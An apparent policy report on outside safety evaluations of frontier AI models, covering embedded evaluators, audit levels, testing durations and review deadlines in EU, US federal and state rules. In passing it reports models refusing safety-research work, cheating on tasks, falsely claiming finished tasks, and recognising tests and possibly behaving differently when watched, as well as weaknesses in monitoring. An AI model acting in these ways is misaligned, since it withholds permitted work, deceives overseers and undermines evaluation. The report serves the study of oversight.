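Evaluators and companies can decide how long a review lasts in three ways, according to Charnock and colleagues. With a fixed duration, they agree on an end date at the start. The company then knows how long it has to provide desks, supervision and engineers' time, which may make it more willing to agree. But until the evaluators have seen the systems, it's hard to know how long the work will take. If they find something strange in the last week, they may not investigate it, because that would mean abandoning the planned tests. At OpenAI, the researchers got four more days because the company was willing to have them back.

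With a flexible duration, evaluators stay until they have finished an agreed set of tests or can answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. They have time to rerun a broken test or follow a surprising lead. But the company can't plan, the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is good enough, and the evaluators may carry on after they have stopped learning much. An upper limit on the visit would help, though it would bring back some of the problems of a fixed date.

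The third option is for evaluators to stay permanently. They can watch the systems change, check months later that a repair still works, and look into an incident without first negotiating a contract. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July. A team that was already there and knew the systems might have started sooner.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because AI companies change so fast. A company may give its agents new tools or rewrite its monitoring a week after the evaluators leave, which makes their findings out of date. Charnock and colleagues think continuous assessment is probably justified already, with a detailed public report at least every three months. If there are too few evaluators for this, they would accept repeated visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents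 or major changes.

The shortage of evaluators is a serious problem, since anyone who sits permanently in one company's office is not testing other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues suggest an approach that would need fewer people. Reviewers would examine slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, at intervals and after a new release or an incident, while software would continuously monitor the things that change quickly. But Rein's findings are a reason for caution, because such software can have blind spots, and it took a person to find Anthropic's.

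Charnock and colleagues point to three American industries with resident inspectors as examples of continuous assessment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, keeps examiners on site at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. Meat producers may slaughter animals for human food only when a federal inspector is present.

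These examples show that companies can work with inspectors permanently in the building. They are weaker evidence that permanent inspectors find more than visiting ones, because Charnock and colleagues describe the arrangements without comparing results. Nuclear plants have permanent inspectors even though they change much more slowly than AI companies, so the speed of change can't be the only reason for the practice. Presumably the damage from a single lapse matters too. The largest difference is in power, because a slaughterhouse can't operate without its inspector, while an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement and keep working.

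### Does being close make evaluators less independent?

Reviewers who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to like them, see problems their way, or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest several remedies.

The evaluator's employer can rotate its people so that none of them stays long enough to become too friendly with the company's staff. Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes a permanent team attractive, because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems again. A cooling-off period can discourage evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and a similar rule covers senior auditors who want a top financial post at a client. Such a rule could make it harder to recruit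 evaluators, though, because so few people are qualified. The employer can also have colleagues who work outside the company check the findings periodically, since they have no friendships there to protect, although they will have seen less of the evidence.

These remedies seem sensible for individuals, although Charnock and colleagues offer them as common practice in other industries and do not test how well they work. They do less about a pressure METR described after only six days at OpenAI. METR depends on good relations with developers, and it wrote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Replacing one METR employee with another would not remove this pressure, and a colleague at METR's office works for an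 organisation with the same worry.

The publication terms probably matter more here. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR stated at the top of the published report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. One reader still objected, in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

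Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and would give evaluators the final say over the text. Brundage and colleagues add standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company under review. These measures address METR's problem more directly than rotation does. But while review is voluntary, the company can still choose to invite no one next time.

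### How much an audit can prove

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it depends on what the company told the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and it was the highest level that existing reviews had reached as of January 2026.

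At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, which could include training records, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They take less on trust and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they would audit continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, because researchers still had to develop some of the methods.

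The evaluators who visited Anthropic and OpenAI had much more inside information than reviewers usually get, but each visit covered too little of the company to count as the broad assessment that AAL-2 requires. AAL-4 looks very distant, because the researchers at OpenAI relied on the company to assemble their data and could not even rule out deception by the AI model that was helping them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* share four authors, so their agreement on the need for deep access is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to do some of these audits.

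### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He also proposed that companies be allowed to redact secrets from evaluators' reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

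OpenAI has since let one METR employee and one Redwood employee attack its internal monitoring in a three-week exercise. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results on 22 October. The longer placements planned under OpenAI's November agreements have not yet begun.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published its assessments on 20 October and 5 November. These assessments cover the company's written case and don't show whether the permanent team that Amodei promised has started work.

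## How long have outside reviewers been given?

Most outside reviewers still get a model only days or weeks before its launch, while companies work out longer placements for them. The dates are scattered through developers' safety reports and evaluators' own posts, many of which leave out how long the review lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects durations that were public up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The figures match Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.5. The entries that depend on miclchen alone are less certain, although most quote a named report.

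In the table, AISI is the British institute and CAISI is the American centre, under the name it had at the time.

| Model and launch | Reviewer | Length | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruiting to launch | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access | miclchen |
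| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Access before launch, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the testing | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
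| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Access | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, with 3 weeks of testing | First access to launch | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues |
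| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing for misalignment | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Window for cyber tests | Anthropic |
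| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | First checkpoint to launch; testing was shorter | Anthropic, miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing | Apollo Research |

Even in a very short review, outside reviewers may test for less time than they have access. METR got o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI launched the model on 12 September. METR had access for nine days before the launch but tested for six, including a weekend.

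### Have reviews become shorter?

Individual reviewers may have had about as much time with Claude Opus 4.6 as with GPT-4, although the first and last rows show outside review shrinking from seven months to three days. The seven months for GPT-4 start when OpenAI began looking for experts, and each expert spent only 10 to 40 hours on the model. An AISI tester working eight hours a day would have spent 24 hours on Claude Opus 4.6 in three days.

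Following one reviewer over time gives a fairer comparison. METR tested o1-preview for six days and had GPT-4.5 for seven. It then had about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its time with OpenAI's models grew during 2025 and then fell a little. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, and then to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure covers only the tests for misalignment, so AISI may have spent longer on that model overall.

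The best-known complaint about shrinking reviews came in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

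Both accounts could be true, because Criddle wrote only that some testers had less than a week. METR had about three weeks with o3, but its seven days with GPT-4.5 fit her description. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for automated tests but less convincing for expert red-teaming.

OpenAI and METR reported different lengths for METR's work on o3. According to miclchen, OpenAI's safety report gave 15 days and METR gave three weeks. OpenAI may have counted only working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them, but nobody seems to have explained the difference. A reader who took "15 days" as calendar days would think the review was about a week shorter than METR reported.

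### METR's four weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. miclchen found no recent model with a longer documented review window. The window was 20 working days, counting from the day METR received the checkpoint to the day before launch, which is the length the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It is unclear whether METR could still use the model in the final week.

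In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR called this evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

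The improvement probably owed more to what METR could see and how it used that information than to the longer window, since by its own count METR had also spent three weeks on o3 that spring. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave the same explanation in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, crediting "increased access (plus improved evals science)" for a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed on earlier models.

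The company also needs time in the last week to act on what reviewers find. METR shared its preliminary results on a Friday and OpenAI launched the following Thursday, which left the company three full working days. That might be enough to adjust a filter, but retraining the model and testing it again would almost certainly have delayed the launch. The gap was shorter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had preliminary findings on Friday 14 November and published its report the following Wednesday.

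Another outside group, Microsoft's AI Red Team, examined several GPT-5 checkpoints over several weeks with more than 70 experts, according to miclchen. This probably took far more expert-hours than METR's work. However, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team isn't independent in the way METR is.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, eight working days after the second checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it did not spend the whole period testing.

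Apollo found no severe misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. To find out whether this suspicion explained the good behaviour, researchers might have to build scenarios that the model takes for real work, or change how strongly it suspects a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided to give no formal assessment. It stated in a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's safety report that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

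AISI had only three working days to test the same model for misalignment, but it did report findings. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research inside a company, and compared the results with those of two earlier Claude models. It found no sabotage. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

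AISI ran into the same difficulty as Apollo, although the model mentioned being evaluated in just 2.3% of interactions in AISI's tests, down from about 11% for the two earlier models. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model could therefore often recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI warned that the model might act differently when it had a real chance for sabotage, and that sabotage might be too rare for the tests to catch.

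Apollo's decision seems right for the question it was asking. Many readers would have taken even an accurate statement that it had found nothing alarming to mean that the model was safe. AISI's findings are useful mainly as comparisons, because three days were enough to show that this model refused less often than its predecessors but not that it was safe.

Apollo can sometimes reach a conclusion even when a model shows awareness of being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo found clear signs of this awareness in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, but still concluded that it had no evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than with earlier models. Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't give dates for Apollo's work, so we can't tell whether Apollo reached a conclusion this time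 because it had longer.

### Why are the windows so short?

One reason is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Charnock and colleagues say a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that tests of an earlier version no longer reliably describe the released one. A company can therefore give reviewers more time with an early version or less time with a late one. SecureBio spent its eight days on two checkpoints that differed slightly from the released GPT-5.5, and planned to repeat its tests on the final model. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions seemed to hold for the released version.

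Safeguards can change even later than the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that outside red-teamers it had brought in confirmed that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks OpenAI had verified. But AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked. An extra month at the start of the review would not have helped, because AISI needed the time after the fix.

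Launch dates are another reason reviews are short. Charnock and colleagues note that a short review is convenient for a developer with a deadline. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before launch, and Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice", according to miclchen. Anthropic's own testers also run short of time. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the company left out 3 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". It also launched the model before publishing its report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. The report was out by 10 February, five days after the launch.

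Developers and evaluators are both short of staff, and a longer review takes up more staff time for both. With more staff, evaluators could do more in the same week, but they would still have to wait for the right checkpoint.

A week of testing also reveals less of what a model can do than it used to. In its week with Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI ran hundreds of cyber challenges, had experts work with the model over several days, and found previously unknown weaknesses in real software. All of its analyses used tens of millions of tokens. OpenAI reported that AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt on its cyber ranges, and that performance was still improving at that limit. To find the most a model can do, reviewers now need much more computing power and often longer runs.

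If governments have to take turns reviewing a model, one of them can also lose most of its time even when the overall window stays the same. According to press reports in September 2026, the US government had asked to test new models before AISI sees them. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on 13 November 2025, 11 days before launch. If CAISI had started its one-week review on 13 November and AISI had waited for it to finish, AISI would have had four days left, two of them a weekend.

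The developer could avoid this by providing the model a week earlier or launching a week later. The two institutes could also share results so that the second need not repeat the first one's tests. This would fit the 2024 agreements, under which the American institute was to collaborate closely with the British one. But a request from Washington does not oblige a company to lengthen the window, and a company in a hurry can most easily respond by giving the British institute less time.

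### What remains unknown

miclchen included only models with a published duration or enough dates to estimate one, and many others had outside reviews whose length is not public. The missing cases could be longer or shorter than the ones in the table. METR also accounts for many of the entries up to November 2025, partly because it often gave dates in its reports. But the list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has no evaluation report between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a period that includes the launches of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

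In the June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed what it had access to, which included the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. METR did not state how long it had this access.

METR's results for Sol also show why the length of a review can be a poor guide to how much reviewers learned. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust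 measurement, and a reviewer could spend a month collecting similar data without getting a clear answer.

For most of the major models since GPT-5.5, we know that outsiders tested them but not how long they had. METR tested Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, and AISI tested Claude Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. AISI and Apollo both examined GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Apollo had three days, but how long AISI had is unknown. METR published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so it presumably had access beforehand, but we don't know for how long. The review periods for Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon are also unknown. Almost nothing is known about how long outsiders have had with Google's models, beyond the "number of weeks" they had with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

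Hardly any of the published durations come with the number of reviewers. AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 could mean a total of 24 hours of testing if one person did it, or 240 if ten did. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether Apollo's three days with Astra took less work than METR's three weeks with GPT-5, or how much less.

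## How long do laws and proposals say review should last?

Rules and proposals that set a length for reviews of frontier models usually allow about four weeks, which is longer than most of the outside reviews whose length is public. The length is only one part of a review clock, which is the rule that sets when a review starts, how long it may run and what happens when time is up.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, and signatories agree to have outside evaluators test them before release.

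On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to develop a framework for early access to frontier models. MeriTalk reported that participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The executive order rules out using the framework to require a licence or advance approval.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, access to a model for review before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The bill is with two House committees. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce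 it again.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | The developer's own teams and independent outside evaluators | The US government | The NSA |
| What starts the clock? | The Code names no starting event | The developer chooses to give access | A planned first release or a substantial modification |
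| How long does it run? | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, given as an example | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Can it run longer? | Yes, if the risk or the method calls for it | 30 days is the stated maximum | Once, by another 30 days |
| What happens when it ends? | The developer decides whether to release | The developer can go ahead | The developer may release if the government has not finished |
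| Do the findings bind? | No, but the developer must explain to the EU's AI Office whether they influenced its decision | No | Generally yes, since release would depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| Who sees the findings? | The AI Office gets any available reports, and evaluators keep control of publication within confidentiality terms | The White House had not published the framework by 10 September | The NSA makes recommendations to the developer |

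The European period of 20 business days is almost as long as the American one of 30 calendar days, since 20 business days are 28 calendar days if no public holiday falls among them. However, the European figure is a minimum, while the order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum. A developer that gave the government a model for only five days would still be within the order's limit.

The order and the Code also set different endpoints for review. Under the order, the government's review time ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Under the Code, evaluations must be finished before the developer places the model on the EU market.

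### The EU's 20 business days

An appendix to the Code on what evaluation teams need says they must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and on how new the method is. For example, the Code says that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". A separate appendix extends the same standard to outside evaluators.

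This wording leaves companies some room for interpretation. A developer could argue that ten days is plenty for a routine automated test, while an evaluator could argue at least as reasonably that 20 days is too few for a new method, such as the experiments Apollo Research thought it would need to develop before it could assess Claude Opus 4.6.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers must have the model for all 20 days. Suppose an outside team spends eight business days designing tests before the model arrives, seven running them and five analysing the results. The team has had 20 days of evaluation time, but only 12 with the model. The text can be read as allowing this, because the time is meant to cover designing tests as well as other tasks. For a team whose tests are ready in advance, 20 days with the model would be much more valuable than 12.

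The Code also requires signatories to give the team adequate computing, staff and engineering support, including help finding the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they must also provide a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company that gave two testers a slow connection would probably fall short of the Code, even if it met the often-quoted figure of 20 days.

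A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases.

The new model may be "similarly safe or safer" than an older model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. It must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a reviewed model might qualify. Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model that has improved at hacking but not at biology could need outside evaluators for hacking risks but not for biological ones.

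The other exception lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and cannot find any. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is sensible if evaluators are scarce, as they seem to be, but it also means that a model can go without outside review because of the shortage. A company that keeps the call open for 20 business days and then gives its evaluators another 20 needs eight weeks, so it has to start looking well before the model is ready.

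At the end of the review, the developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and signatories promise not to release a model if it isn't. They must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests. An inconclusive review therefore doesn't block a release, but the developer should treat it as a reason for caution.

The AI Office should receive a full report on the model by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends a shorter interim version without delay. The office may therefore not see the full results until three weeks after the public starts using the model. The report has to describe the access and other resources that outside evaluators had, so the office could find out how long reviews lasted even if the company never tells the public.

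Some of the Code's outside testing comes after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. A launch date doesn't limit the time available for this testing, but the testing can only find problems in models that users already have access to.

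### A standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates the current text to 4 December 2025.

AEF-1 is meant for outsiders who evaluate a developer's systems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied it to twelve evaluation projects, including joint testing exercises between countries, and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly. An evaluator can use AEF-1's minimum conditions to turn down a review on poor terms, and has a stronger position if others do the same. But the developer can then release the model without review by any of them, unless it has signed the EU Code or a law requires it to find an evaluator.

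### Why 30 days in Washington?

An earlier draft of the executive order gave 90 days, and the final version gives 30. Published evidence for either number is hard to find. Nobody seems to have shown, for example, that reviewers find most of the serious problems in the first month, or that they keep finding many in the third. The Code cites no study for its 20 business days either.

The closest thing to evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's rough estimate that a full testing effort takes several weeks. Thirty days would allow for that if the tools are ready and the model doesn't change during testing. Ninety days would help most with the slowest work, such as trials with volunteers, but would barely have covered the laboratory phase of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

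Ninety days would also have been a long wait for a developer. If OpenAI had handed GPT-5 to the government on 7 August 2025, the day it actually released the model, and waited 90 days, the release would have come on 5 November. Two weeks after that, METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. A developer working at this pace would often have a better model nearly ready by the time the government had finished reviewing the last one.

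This matters more when the arrangement is voluntary, since a company that dislikes the terms can stay out. A 30-day limit that most companies accept might lead to more testing than a 90-day limit that most refuse. This argument supports a shorter period only for voluntary schemes, because a legislature that can require review doesn't need companies to agree to its length.

Gottheimer has focused on the order being voluntary. On the day Trump signed it, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained in his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that it "lacks real teeth". His own bill also starts with 30 days of review and allows at most 60. The NSA could extend a review only once, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported when he announced the bill in September.

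He presents the bill as a way to release AI safely without stifling innovation. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His point about clearances is a good one, because someone testing whether a model knows how to build a radiological weapon may need to compare its answers with classified information, which few private evaluators could see.

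The NSA's reviews would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They might not cover a model that deceives its developers or goes beyond its instructions. They would also come before a release, so they could miss an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The Code addresses both gaps somewhat better, because it lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess and requires lighter tests throughout development.

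### What if the government misses its deadline?

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government failed to complete the review in time. For example, if the NSA received a model on 1 March, the 30 days would run out on 31 March. If the agency extended the review to 30 April and still hadn't finished by then, the developer could release the model without having any recommendations to carry out.

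Without a rule like this, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing their review, and the developer would have no decision to challenge in court. A firm date also lets the company plan its launch and gives the agency a reason to hire enough people and start promptly. Drug regulators work to deadlines for similar reasons, although deadlines can affect the quality of their decisions.

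Reviewers are most likely to run late when a model is complicated, when it does something they don't understand, or when several companies submit models at once. At least the first two are reasons to review a model for longer. A reviewer who notices something strange on day 55 would have five days to investigate it and make a recommendation, and if the review ran past the deadline, the company could release the model before the reviewer had resolved the concern.

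A developer might also gain by submitting material slowly. If the review period starts when the NSA gets the model, but the training records arrive three weeks later, the agency has lost much of its time. The bill leaves the detailed regulations to the Commerce Department, working with the Defense Department and the NSA. They could start the period only when the submission is complete, or pause it while the agency waits for an answer. Companies would then worry that officials could prolong the review by repeatedly asking for more documents.

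A Senate bill takes nearly the opposite approach. Under S.2938, according to the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting its requirements, which include taking part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The ban contains no date after which a company may go ahead anyway. Anyone who broke it would pay at least $1 million a day. (The bill also mentions 90 days, but that is how long the department would have to set up the programme.)

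This would prevent a release from going ahead only because an office was short of staff, but it would make government delays much more expensive for developers. The penalty may also be too small to deter the richest developers. At the minimum rate, releasing a month early would cost $30 million, which a company might pay to get ahead of a competitor.

A middle option would be to allow a limited release when the deadline is missed. The developer could share the model with selected partners while the reviewers finished, and release it to the public later. None of the three clocks in the table works this way, although the order already treats sharing with trusted partners as a separate step.

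### Rules that set a frequency or a duty

US states have so far mostly avoided setting a number of days for testing. Illinois's law, SB 315, instead requires a yearly compliance audit that doesn't delay any particular release.

A yearly audit is a poor way to check models, because they change much faster than a company's procedures. Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, among others. If an auditor had visited each July, most of these models would have been out for months before the auditor checked whether OpenAI had tested them as promised. Staff might still be more careful if they knew an auditor would ask for the test results.

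California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. The developer must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A company could comply by stating that no outsiders were involved, but the law makes it harder to be vague about this, and readers can compare companies' answers.

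New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline applies only after an incident, so it gives reviewers no time with a model before release.

Besides setting a testing period, the EU Code requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk. They must update a report sooner if something seriously weakens their case that the risk is acceptable, such as a serious incident or a better testing method. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it has to finish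 the new assessment before it releases the change. This seems to suit the way companies build AI better than a single review at launch, because a model can become more dangerous when its developer gives it new tools or more computing power.

Congress could override some of the state rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate models after release and pass general laws that also apply to AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft might block Illinois's audits if a court decided that they regulate how companies develop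 models rather than what companies do afterwards.

The draft would replace the state requirements with some federal ones. It defines "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. Obernolte and Trahan later turned one part of it into a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. If Congress passed the audit bill without the American AI Security Act, American developers would face more outside scrutiny of their procedures, but the government would still not be guaranteed time to review a model before release.

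### Could the reviewers use the time?

Thirty days of review are useful only if the government has staff to do the work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, is the obvious candidate for voluntary reviews because it already has agreements with the main developers. But the Associated Press reports that it has only about $10 million a year, has no permanent head and no longer publishes its research.

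CAISSI's whole budget would pay for the computing in about 25 investigations like METR's six days at OpenAI, at $400,000 each, with nothing left for salaries. The centre doesn't need to investigate every model this way, and companies usually let reviewers use their models for free. Still, its budget can fund few reviews in which software reads millions of words and people check the results.

It is possible to estimate roughly how many testers a 30-day clock would need. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, as they explained in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose ten companies each submit three models a year, and each review takes the full 30 days. On an average day the number of reviews under way would be

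10 × 3 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5.

If each review needs six testers, the agency needs about 15 people working only on reviews. If every review also uses the extension, it needs 30. Launches are also unevenly spaced. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month, so an agency with just enough staff for the average number of launches would sometimes fall behind. Under the American AI Security Act, an agency that fell far enough behind would have to let a model through before finishing its review.

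That bill gives the job to the NSA, which is far larger than CAISI and has deep experience of hacking and computer security. It is less clear how many of its staff could judge whether a model helps with growing a virus. It could borrow experts from other government offices, but those offices would need to have enough of them. The draft Great American AI Act would instead give CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre, the firm legal basis it lacks and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, about ten times what it has now. Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

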